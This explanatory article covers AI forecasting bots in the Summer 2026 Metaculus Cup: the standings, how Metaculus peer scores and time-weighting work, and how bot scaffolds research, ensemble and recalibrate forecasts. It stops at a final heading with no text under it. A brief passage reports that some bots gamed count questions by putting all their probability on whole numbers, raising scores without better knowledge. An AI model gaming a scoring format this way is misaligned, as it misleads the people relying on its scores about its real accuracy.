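# How AI Forecasting Systems Won the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, and What the Win Shows

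## What happened in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an online forecasting contest run by the website Metaculus. People and computer programs assign probabilities to future events, such as an election result or a military strike, and score points according to how well those probabilities match what happens. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer edition, with humans third and fourth. No AI system had won the Cup before, and in July Metaculus users had put the chance of an AI win that summer at 15%.

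Mantic, a London company that builds forecasting systems, had one of the top two entries. Its team wrote in Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) that, for the first time in the Cup, two AI systems, including Mantic's, had outperformed all of the more than 600 human forecasters.

### The contest and its questions

Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, that runs a forecasting platform for "topics of global importance" (Metaculus, 2026). Its users answer questions narrow enough that someone can settle them later, a step forecasters call resolution. One question from an earlier Cup was "Will Thailand experience a military coup before September 2025?" (*AI Is Learning to Predict the Future*, 2025). Users answer with a probability rather than yes or no.

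Some questions have more than two possible answers. In mid-2026, a Metaculus question about Iceland's August referendum on the European Union divided the possible Yes vote into four bands. The combined forecast from 74 people gave a 67.1% chance that Yes would get half the vote or less and lose, a 21.2% chance that it would get between 50% and 53%, and smaller chances for the two higher bands. Metaculus calls this combined forecast the Community Prediction and gives recent forecasts more weight in it.

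It is hard to judge a single probability by its outcome, because an event given a 67% chance may fail to happen even if the forecaster judged it perfectly. Over many questions, though, an observer can check calibration, which is whether events that a forecaster rates at 67% happen about 67% of the time. A contest therefore needs a fair number of questions and a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Metaculus runs three Cups a year, each four months long, with new questions every Monday and $5,000 in prizes. Bots can't win prize money, but in its announcement of a separate tournament for bots, Metaculus (2026) recommended the Cup to bot makers as a way to measure their bots against people, and called it the site's most popular human tournament.

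### Where the idea of testing forecasters came from

Contests like this descend from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would come next. Tetlock collected checkable predictions from a widening range of experts, then waited to see which came true. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*, which showed that the experts had done barely better than chance.

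In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner described a small group of people who were good at prediction and the habits that seemed to make them accurate. Many were volunteers with no professional background in politics. Tetlock called them superforecasters, and the word now covers anyone with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. It is also a trademark of Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the research.

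Harford points out that experts and AI models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly. Either can easily produce a persuasive account of why something happened. A forecast is harder to fake because nobody knows the answer when the question is asked. That is a large part of why researchers have started using forecasting to test AI systems' judgment, apart from any use the forecasts themselves may have.

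### What a forecasting bot is

A forecasting bot is a program that researches a question and submits a probability without human help. It usually reasons with a large language model, an AI model trained on text, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The bot's maker builds a scaffold around the model, which is code that makes it search for evidence, split the question into parts, work on the question several times and combine the answers.

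For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked the system of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. Two minutes in, the system had started three subordinate research agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. The bot of another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence that the bots are accurate, since all three could be wrong together and nobody will know before 2040. Testing whether a forecaster is good or merely sounds good requires questions that resolve soon, like the Cup's.

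Speed is the bots' obvious advantage. De Neufville (2026) estimated in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model does in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has a stake in the matter. According to the same post, the top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, so the people who finished third and fourth in the Cup may well have used a language model. The Cup therefore compares programs working alone with people who are free to use them.

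### The standings

There is good evidence that Mantic was one of two AI systems that beat every human in the Cup, but not that it came first. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article published under an AI agent's byline on a Russian-language technology site, reports that Mantic won outright against 676 people. Mantic's own post, published a month later, says only that Mantic was one of two systems ahead of the humans. A company that had won outright would normally say so. Eclibra's headline also carelessly calls all 676 entrants superforecasters, although the Cup is open to beginners, but the head count is consistent with Mantic's "600+".

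De Neufville published the leaderboard as it stood on 20 August, sixteen days before the result. These are interim scores, not final ones:

| Place on 20 August | Account | Entrant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | human | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | human | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | bot | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places that day, but Mantic's was about 88 points behind benshindel and 55 behind Hippopotamus_bartholomeus, and it had to overtake both before the close to finish ahead of every human. A late swing of that size is unsurprising in this contest, because many Cup questions are about whether something will happen before the season's end, and those where nothing happens tend to resolve together in the last days. Because of the swing, the August table is a poor guide to where laertes and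 cassi finished.

Neither de Neufville nor Alexander identifies the maker of Laertes when discussing the standings, but Alexander lists it separately from manticAI and Preseen's entry. Laertes had already reached the top ten in the spring.

In August the bots were chasing two strong human forecasters near the top, at least one of whom was not a seasoned professional. Benshindel (Ben Shindel) had also been in the spring top ten. Hippopotamus_bartholomeus had placed third for accuracy in a student forecasting competition that RAND, the American policy research organisation, ran with Metaculus on 21 policy questions.

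### How the bots climbed

A year earlier, a bot finishing in the top ten was news. Mantic's bot finished eighth in the Summer 2025 Cup, soon after the company came out of stealth with $4 million in early funding. Tech.eu reported the launch in *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). The company was founded by Toby Shevlane, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and Ben Day, who has a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning.

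Metaculus' *What will be the ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025) asked how the top bot would compare with the top five participants that summer. According to *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future*, forecasters expected the best bot to reach about 40% of the top humans' performance, and Mantic's bot passed 80%. Shevlane called the result "actually kind of mind-blowing".

In the Fall 2025 Cup, the same bot came fourth in a field of 539 human forecasters. Mantic reports that it beat six professionals. It did less well that quarter in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on company earnings, share returns and bond yields, where it came 17th of 147 entrants but still had the best AI score.

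Then a different bot took the lead. Preseen's bot came third in the Spring 2026 Cup, behind two humans, and manticAI and laertes also made the top ten. South Park Commons, an investor in Preseen, counted 1,283 entrants. By July, Preseen's entry had dropped to 40th in the summer standings.

So the sequence of eighth, fourth, third and first describes the best bot of each season, which was not always the same bot. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the more bots enter, the more likely it is that at least one has a very good season, even if none of them improves. Mantic's own record is harder to attribute to chance. Its bot finished in the top ten of four Cups in a row, each with a different set of questions, and its most recent finish was its highest.

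Before the summer win, Preseen's bot had already beaten a whole field of people on Metaculus by winning Market Pulse outright in the second quarter of 2026. South Park Commons calls that the first victory of a bot over humans in any Metaculus tournament. Market Pulse covers only finance, where data are plentiful and well ordered. Until September, no bot had come first in the Cup, which ranges over elections, wars and referendums.

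### What forecasters had expected

Metaculus users had already answered several versions of the question of when AI would outperform human forecasters. The oldest, *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021), was about making Metaculus forecasts. At one point the median answer of 166 forecasters was August 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2026 to February 2040. They therefore gave about a one-in-four chance that it would happen before the spring of 2026. In 2025, Metaculus's chief executive, Deger Turan, spoke of AI matching top forecasters by 2029.

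People who extrapolated from test scores expected it sooner. Alexander wrote that they had long predicted 2026 or 2027, and did a similar calculation in July 2026. Metaculus had tracked how commercial models without specialised scaffolds scored against its Pro Forecasters, whom it pays because of their strong records on the site. It had also estimated that a good scaffold raised scores as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander extended the models' trend to July, added nine months of progress, and got a score of about 31 for the best bots, against 36 for the professionals. If scores kept rising by 0.9 points a month, the bots would close that gap in about half a year, around the start of 2027. Several people in the field told Alexander that nine months was too low, which would make the date earlier.

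In the same weeks, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030. The result does not prove the 15% wrong, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. But the estimate does look low given what was already public. Three bots were in the spring top ten, and two of them were there again in the July standings. Alexander thought the evidence showed that the best humans and bots were about equal, and a forecaster who agreed had reason to go higher.

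Winning one Cup also does not establish that an AI system is a better forecaster than everyone it beat. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. De Neufville withdrew that judgment in August 2026, but still described recent tournament placings as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported for Metaculus on a stricter test held that same summer. Ten Pro Forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but the margin was too small to distinguish from chance. In one snapshot, Metaculus users gave a 98% probability to *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?*, and the reasons listed included the bots' strong showing in a recent Cup.

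By November, Alexander (2026) was citing the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. In July, Alexander had still guessed that humans were very slightly better at everything except finance.

Alexander quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligent AI in the near term, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance in the events themselves, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit this sets. In chess, by contrast, human limitations left machines plenty of room to do better. The Summer 2026 result is compatible with their view, because a bot that only matched the best humans would also win some Cups.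 Only a run of wins by a widening margin would refute them, and Alexander expected two more years of results to settle the question.

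## How the Cup's questions are set and scored

### From draft to resolution

Metaculus staff write many of the site's questions, but any logged-in user can propose one. Metaculus-appointed moderators choose among the proposals and edit them, aiming for wording that leaves no room for argument about whether the outcome met the terms. When Metaculus launched the Cup in May 2025, it planned to list about four questions each Friday and open them on Monday, so that entrants had a weekend to start their research and point out flaws in the wording. Staff could add more questions when news broke. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a season has about fifty questions, such as "Will the US attack Iran?"

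Some questions are multiple-choice rather than yes/no, like the one on Iceland's referendum. Exactly one option can come true, and the forecaster divides 100% probability among the options. For a numeric question, the forecaster draws a curve that spreads probability over a range of values. One numeric question, on the average number of new jobless claims in the United States in July 2021, resolved at 395,000.

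Each question has an opening date and a closing date, after which nobody can change a forecast. Many Cup questions close early, while others stay open for the whole season. Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question. If they can't establish what happened, they resolve it as ambiguous, and if the wording is defective, they annul it. For example, one question asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before 31 December 2022. No clear evidence of the number emerged, so the administrators resolved it as ambiguous. Under the Metaculus competition rules, ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards the ranking. Metaculus may correct a resolution later, but it generally doesn't change the ranking after announcing the winners.

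### When entrants can see the crowd's forecast

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens, usually for two to three days and sometimes for weeks in tournaments, according to its note on scoring choices. In June 2026, for example, 19 people had forecast whether the Community Prediction would beat the journalist Dylan Matthews, Metaculus's guest forecaster for the summer, but their combined forecast would not be released for another week.

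The delay in publishing the Community Prediction stops the first few forecasts from anchoring everyone else's. It also limits copying, which would otherwise be a decent strategy because the Community Prediction is a median and is usually more accurate than most of the forecasts that go into it. Once it is public, anyone can copy it or use it as a starting point, and the general competition rules do not forbid bots from doing so. By default, Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction, so bots can learn from the human crowd later in a question, but people who consult the figure learn nothing from the bots.

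### Rules for bots

Bots appear in the same ranking as people but can't win prizes. People who use AI tools must submit forecasts that reflect their own decisions and understanding. The general rules allow each participant one entry and disqualify anyone who makes more. This matters because a company with five bots in the Cup would have five chances to do well by luck.

Metaculus words the limit differently for its separate bot tournaments. The *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one *prize-eligible* bot per user, and Preseen had two bots in the top five.

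### The peer score

Each forecast first receives a log score, the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of 100% scores 0, and any lower probability gives a negative score. On a multiple-choice question, only the probability given to the correct option counts.

The Cup then compares forecasters with one another. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it, the peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100:

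peer score = 100 × (ln of your probability on the outcome − the mean of the others' ln)

Suppose that Ann says an event is 90% likely, Bob says 70% and Cam says 50%. If it happens, their log scores are −0.105, −0.357 and −0.693. The mean of Bob's and Cam's is −0.525, so Ann scores 100 × (−0.105 + 0.525), or about +42. If the event doesn't happen, the relevant probabilities are 10%, 30% and 50%, and the same steps give very different results:

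| Forecaster | Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | +42 | −135 |
| Bob | 70% | +4 | +29 |
| Cam | 50% | −46 | +106 |
| Sum | | 0 | 0 |

The columns sum to zero whatever people forecast. Ann's score includes her lead over Bob, and Bob's includes the same number with a minus sign, so every pair cancels out. A peer score therefore measures only how well someone did relative to the other forecasters. Cam earns 106 points for a 50% forecast if the event doesn't happen, because the other two were further from the truth. Relative scoring also adjusts for difficulty, since nobody gains much on a question that everyone finds easy.

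### Why honesty pays and overconfidence costs

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. Some obvious rules fail this test. For example, a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome would teach them to exaggerate. Metaculus calculates that if the question were whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% would average 0.72 points under this rule, while an answer of 5% would average 0.80.

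The log score doesn't have this problem. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected log score is

q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expression is highest at p = q, the honest answer. Metaculus subtracts the others' average to get the peer score, but the forecaster's own answer doesn't affect that average, so the best answer stays the same.

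However, errors of the same size can lower a forecaster's expected score by different amounts. If the true chance in the example is 70%, Bob is exactly right, and Ann and Cam are each 20 percentage points off. Weighting the table's two columns by 70% and 30% gives expected scores of about +12 for Bob, −1 for Cam and −11 for Ann. Ann's expected score is lower than Cam's because her error was towards certainty.

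The penalty for being wrong grows steeply as a forecast nears 0% or 100%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9 points if the forecaster is right and subtracts 230 if not, so it raises the expected score only when the chance of being wrong is below about 0.4%. Metaculus limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. It gives the worst possible peer score as −691, which matches 100 × ln(0.001/0.999). One miss of that size, held for the whole time a question was open, would have erased the 660.6 points with which laertes led the Cup on 20 August.

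Metaculus chose this severity because it wanted a score that is sensitive to rare, consequential events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. Many forecasting studies instead use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. It is also proper, but it penalizes a wrong 99% forecast (0.980) almost the same as a wrong 99.9% forecast (0.998).

### Numeric questions

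Metaculus scores numeric questions the same way, but uses the height of the forecaster's curve at the true value instead of a probability. Forecasters get no extra credit for a near miss. Metaculus considered rules that would give some, but kept the simpler method after a survey found users fairly evenly divided. If the true value falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes/no prediction of whether that would happen.

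Metaculus seems to halve peer scores on numeric questions so that these questions don't outweigh the others, though its published formula doesn't include this step. It explicitly does the same when it compares numeric forecasts with chance. Metaculus keeps the height of a curve between 0.01 and about 35, so the formula in an earlier version of its FAQ would allow a peer score of up to 100 × ln(35/0.01), or 816. The maximum that Metaculus lists is 408, exactly half.

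Suppose one forecaster spreads probability evenly over the whole range, which gives a height of 1 everywhere, and a rival spreads it evenly over one quarter of the range, which gives a height of 4 there. After the halving, the rival scores about 69 points more than the first forecaster if the true value lies in that quarter, and about 230 points less if it lies elsewhere. Making the curve too narrow is therefore the numeric version of Ann's mistake.

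### How time enters the score

In the Cup, people and bots can change their forecasts at any time until the question closes, and Metaculus averages each forecaster's peer score over the whole time the question is open. A forecast that stands for a day counts 24 times as much as one that stands for an hour. Forecasters score zero for the time before their first forecast.

For example, a forecaster might say 80% for all ten days that a question is open, while everyone else says 50% for the first five days and, after some news, 70% for the last five. If the question resolves Yes, the forecaster leads the crowd by 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or 47 points, in the first half and by 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or 13 points, in the second.

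| When the forecaster says 80% | First five days | Last five days | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 47 | 13 | +30 |
| From day six | 0 | 13 | +7 |

The same correct forecast earns more than four times as many points when made early. The late forecaster misses the first half of the scoring period, which is worth more points because few others agreed with the forecast then.

Updating a forecast can add as much to a score as insight does, even when there is no news. For example, an event might have a 30% chance of happening in the next 90 days, with the same risk each day. If it hasn't happened by halfway, the forecast should be 16%, and if it still hasn't happened ten days before the end, 4%. If the event never happens, a forecaster who lowers the forecast steadily will finish about 18 points ahead of one who leaves it at 30%. The forecaster who updates does worse if the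 event happens late, but scores better on average because the scoring rule is proper.

Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's life unless the forecaster confirms or changes it. Once the forecast is withdrawn, the forecaster stops scoring on that question. Users can lengthen this period in their settings, but anyone who keeps the default must return about nine times per question to keep a forecast active throughout, or about 450 times over fifty questions.

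When an event happens before a question's scheduled close, Metaculus gives everyone a score of zero for the remaining time. If a question was due to run for 100 days and resolves Yes after ten, a steady lead of 47 points shrinks to 4.7. Without this rule, forecasters could game any question about whether something will happen by a deadline. Such a question can resolve early only as Yes, so they could say 99% at first and lower it later.

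Metaculus gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of being fired at a review this week and, if not fired then, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. If early resolutions earned full scores, honest forecasts would average +36 on a scale where 0 is chance, while forecasting 99% in the first week would average +68. When the time remaining after an early resolution counts as zero, honest forecasts average +56 and the 99% strategy averages +48. The drawback is that forecasters earn most of their points on questions that run their full course, often because nothing happened.

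### From scores to a ranking and a prize

A forecaster's rank depends on the sum of their peer scores across all the Cup's questions. A skipped question adds zero. Metaculus can give less weight to closely related questions, so that one surprise doesn't count several times.

Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, so someone with half as many points as another forecaster gets a quarter as much money. A negative total earns nothing. In the totals that de Neufville published for 20 August, benshindel had about 6% more points than Hippopotamus_bartholomeus and would have received about 12% more money if the season had ended with those totals. Squaring encourages people to answer more questions and answer them sooner. It could also tempt them to gamble on a big total, but Metaculus considers the method essentially proper, meaning that forecasters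 do best by reporting what they believe, when a tournament has enough independent questions.

In the first season, $3,500 of the $5,000 prize pool was for forecasting and $1,500 was for the ten best comments, according to the launch post, christian's *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live, $5,000 Prize Pool* (2025). Metaculus no longer pays forecasting prizes below $50, so at most 70 people could have shared the $3,500. For the fall 2026 season, Metaculus promised to add $2,500 to the pool if the Community Prediction beats that season's guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras.

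### What this does for a bot

The ranking adds up each forecaster's scores, so one who averages 12 points on all fifty questions beats one who averages 20 on half of them, by 600 to 500. Metaculus also sums scores in its bot tournaments, because a few lucky answers can produce a high average. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, FutureSearch's bot had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of 297 questions. Answering more questions doesn't help everyone, since a forecaster who expects to score below average does better by staying out.

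A bot that is better than the field can get full coverage with little effort. Its maker can set it to answer every question soon after it opens and to run again every day, even when the only change is that the deadline is closer, while a person has to find time to do this. Metaculus acknowledges that some forecasters score poorly because they were too busy to update, and that this makes judgment harder to measure. Its main bot tournaments avoid this problem by scoring the forecast that stands at one set time, and Metaculus tells bot makers that their bots don't need to update their forecasts.

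Skipped questions and late forecasts could easily have affected the order at the top. On 20 August, laertes led benshindel by 40 points. Spread over fifty questions, benshindel's total comes to about 12 points each, so a forecaster of that standard who skipped three or four questions, or started late on several more, would lose about 40 points. The totals alone don't show whether that happened, and forecasters near the top probably skip very few questions.

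Metaculus has considered a leaderboard that would count only each person's last forecast before the crowd's forecast becomes visible. Using it for the summer Cup would remove the reward for constant updating and prevent anyone from copying the crowd, so the scores would more closely compare the bots' judgment with that of the people they beat.

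## How a forecasting bot turns a question into a probability

Anyone can paste a forecasting question into a language model and get a percentage back. A bot's scaffold adds other steps around that request. It may check the resolution criteria, split up the question, search for information, and throw out old or irrelevant pages. It may also look for a base rate (how often events of that kind have happened before), consider the case for each answer, combine several forecasts, and adjust the final number. Few bots take every step, and their makers disagree about which ones help.

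### Four designs

The template bots are the simplest. Metaculus publishes their code as a starting point for bot makers and runs dozens of copies, each with a different language model, in FutureEval, its series of bot tournaments. Metaculus says the bots generally do one internet search, usually through the news service AskNews, and put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt begins "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job." Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be No and one way it could be Yes. The bot runs this prompt five times and combines the answers.

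Cassi, the company behind one of the bots near the top of the Cup in August, uses a longer sequence of stages. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, included Cassi's own account of the system in January 2026. At that time, the system wrote sub-questions and search queries, retrieved pages through the search service Tavily, and filtered them for relevance and date. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, then made forecasts, and another model analysed their reasoning to produce the final number. By July, Cassi had refined how the system gathers and organises information but kept the overall architecture, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

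GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, focuses on research. It runs AskNews, two Perplexity research models and a GPT-5 web search in parallel. It then runs the forecast multiple times and checks the result against the platform's rules. This description comes from the bot's maker, and Metaculus doesn't endorse any part of it as the reason the bot won.

Jan Flatley-Feldman's Nostreambot placed 11th that spring, the highest of any bot with public code. No-Stream's *Metaculus Forecasting Bot*, on GitHub, describes an early version that used GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, with Perplexity as a backup if AskNews failed. Flatley-Feldman later added Grok, xAI's model, because its forecasts are less similar to those of the other models.

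| Bot | Research | Forecasts | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template bot | one search | one model, same prompt, five runs | combines the five |
| Cassi | sub-questions, search, filtering | several models | another model reads their reasoning |
| GreeneiBot2 | several research processes in parallel | multiple runs | combines the runs |
| Nostreambot | AskNews and Grok's search | several models | median |

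### Reading the question

Many of the worst losses happen because a bot misreads the question. Metaculus's questions assume that the event has not happened yet, but a bot that finds a similar event in the news may conclude that the question is already settled and submit a probability close to 100%. The template prompt therefore states that nothing has yet satisfied the criteria. When Metaculus collected advice from 37 bot makers in spring 2026, one reported losing 90 peer points by leaving this statement out. Another said that a similar missing instruction caused a loss almost twice as large as the bot's next worst.

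Running several models doesn't necessarily prevent a bot from misreading a question's resolution criteria. One bot maker found that every supposedly independent forecaster in the ensemble had made the same silly assumption about them.

The criteria often name a web page that will settle the question, and a program that downloads only the page's text may miss a number in a chart or an interactive table. To avoid this, GreeneiBot2 takes screenshots of linked pages and has a model read them. Bots can also make mistakes with numbers they can read. Nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a units error.

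### Finding the evidence

In agentic search, the model reads the first results and then decides what to look for next, while a bot that searches only once has to guess in advance what it will need to know. Metaculus, in a review of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, rates the evidence for agentic search as strong. It cites tests of AIA Forecaster, a research system that did better with agentic search than without it. In a live test, removing search altogether worsened that system's Brier score by a factor of 3.6.

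*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent of this kind. At each of up to ten steps, the model chooses an action, such as a web search or a database lookup, and rewrites a short summary containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. On 400 past questions, keeping this summary improved accuracy with two Gemini models but not with GPT-5.4, and Murphy doesn't know why.

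One of Murphy's examples asked whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent started at 50% and dropped to 5% after its first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised its forecast to 65% when it found President Trump's executive order and read that Google Maps had changed its label. The next seven steps didn't change the forecast. At the last step, the agent connected two things it had already noticed, that the site used fixed map images and that people had to edit them by hand. It submitted 28%, and the question resolved No.

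More searching brings in more irrelevant and outdated text, so Cassi filters its results. Recent information matters because many questions depend on a figure that changes every week. One maker in the spring survey blamed many of their bot's mistakes on not having the latest value. Another told their bot to give less weight to what politicians said and more to what they had done.

### Making the first forecast

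A base rate gives the model a starting point before it reads any news. The maker who relied on base rates most heavily built a library of them for different types of question and limited how far the language model could move the forecast from the relevant one. The template prompt encourages similar caution, but less strictly, by including a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice on Metaculus, where about 70% of yes/no questions resolve No.

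Asking for both a Yes scenario and a No scenario is a simple way to make the model argue both sides. More elaborate debates have a poor record. One bot maker began with 13 roles, including proponents, opponents and domain analysts, and ended up with two models because the rest added cost without a matching gain in accuracy. Metaculus tried giving models different personalities and found little or no improvement, though its experiment had only 30 questions.

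In Murphy's tests, a model forecast better when it stated probabilities directly than when a formula calculated them. Murphy had the model judge how typical each new piece of evidence would be if the answer were Yes and if it were No, then updated the probability with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The best version of this method scored 65.7 on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Letting the model state a new probability at each step scored 70.4 on the same evidence. The formula probably did worse because news reports repeat one another, so treating each as new evidence counts the same fact several times. Murphy tried to correct for this by giving each piece of evidence less weight, but the formula still did worse.

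On numeric questions, the bot needs a whole cumulative probability curve, but a model usually supplies only a few points on it. Nostreambot joins the points with PCHIP, a method that draws a smooth curve without adding bumps or dips between them, because cumulative probability can never fall as the value rises. Some bots exploited the format on questions about counts, such as aircraft deliveries, by putting all their probability on whole numbers and none in between. This raised their scores without any better knowledge of the answer. People drawing a curve on a screen can't easily do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format with separate outcomes when it notices the problem.

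### Why bots forecast more than once

The same bot can give very different answers to the same question. Murphy's agent tried the WorldAtlas question five times, and different searches led it to different conclusions. The run described above ended at 28%, while the other four averaged about 64%.

Averaging helps for a reason that can be written exactly. If p̄ is the average of several forecasts p and the outcome y is 1 or 0, then

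(p̄ − y)² = average of (p − y)² − average of (p − p̄)²

The left side is the Brier score of the average forecast. The first term on the right is the average Brier score of the individual forecasts, and the second measures their spread. The average forecast therefore always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. It can still be worse than the best individual forecast. On WorldAtlas, the average was 57%, further from the truth than the forecast from the run that had found the fixed maps.

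A second run of the same model therefore helps less than a run of an equally good model that makes different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested this at Mantic on 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 bot tournament. They tried all 101 permitted ways to divide five forecasts among five models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

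Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. Leaving it out of the combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could stand in for the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, which inflates its score, and they treat the effect sizes as only indicative.

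*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) found that picking models to be as different from one another as possible didn't reliably improve a group's forecasts, but picking representatives of distinct styles of reasoning did better than picking at random. Weak members can also make a group's forecasts worse, and in Metaculus's spring data, teams of more than about ten bots got worse as they grew.

There is less agreement on whether a model should combine the forecasts. Cassi has one model do this after reading the others' reasoning. Murphy tried a similar method and found it worse than a plain average. Research reviewed in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model.

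### From five forecasts to one number

Suppose a bot's five runs give 62%, 74%, 80%, 83% and 95%. The median, the middle value, is 80%, and the mean is 79%.

Some bots instead average the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%, and their size grows without limit as a forecast approaches 0% or 100%. In this example, the average converts back to 82%. The methods differ more when one run is badly wrong. If the fifth run had mistakenly treated the event as having already happened and returned 99.9%, the median would still be 80% and the mean would round to 80%, but the log-odds average would rise to 91%.

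The bot may then correct for habitual error. If events that it rates at 80% have happened only 70% of the time, it should lower such forecasts. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, does this with one formula:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The maker finds a and b by fitting the formula to the bot's past forecasts and their outcomes. A well-calibrated bot would get a = 0 and b = 1, which leaves its forecasts unchanged. If b is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. If b is above 1, they move towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing. A negative a lowers every forecast, which suits a bot that tends to overestimate the chance of Yes.

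With invented values of a = −0.2 and b = 0.8, the example continues like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Median of the five forecasts | 80% |
| Old log-odds, ln(0.80/0.20) | 1.39 |
| New log-odds, −0.2 + 0.8 × 1.39 | 0.91 |
| Converted back, 1/(1 + e^−0.91) | 71% |
| Cap between 2% and 98% | no change |
| Submitted forecast | 71% |

Under the Cup's scoring, a forecaster who moves from 80% to 71% loses 12 points if the event happens and gains 37 if it doesn't, assuming the forecast stands for the whole question. The change raises the average score if such events happen less than about 76% of the time.

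Recalibration has improved forecasts slightly in tests. When Metaculus applied it to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, the average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. For comparison, answering 50% to every yes/no question scores 0.25. Metaculus also cites a 2024 system by Phan and colleagues whose score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 on 177 past questions.

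Newer models may need the correction less. Murphy saw small gains with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 but no clear gain with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cassi skips the step because it finds current models broadly well calibrated already. Several makers in the spring survey tried extremizing and dropped it. The usual argument for extremizing is that people in a crowd each hold different evidence, which makes their average too cautious. Five runs of one bot mostly find the same evidence, so the argument applies to them much less.

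The cap, the last adjustment in the table, limits the log score's heavy penalty for a confident forecast that turns out wrong. It lowers the score by only about 2 points each time a 99.9% forecast would have been right.

A bot can also check its forecast against other people's. If Cassi's forecast differs sharply from a market price, the system has a model review the forecast. In Bastani and colleagues' data, this review improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of AI forecasts. That is as large as many of the gains from recalibration, but it makes the bot's forecasts depend partly on the market, and it can't help on a question that nobody else has answered.

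### Submitting and updating

Software faults can stop a bot from submitting a good forecast. Some bots lose answers because the program can't pick out the final number from the model's text. One maker added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions, and the bot then submitted 50% for everything else without any warning. Flatley-Feldman estimated that nostreambot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

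Updating matters in the Cup but not in the main bot tournaments, where each question stays open for only an hour and a half.

### The model or the scaffold

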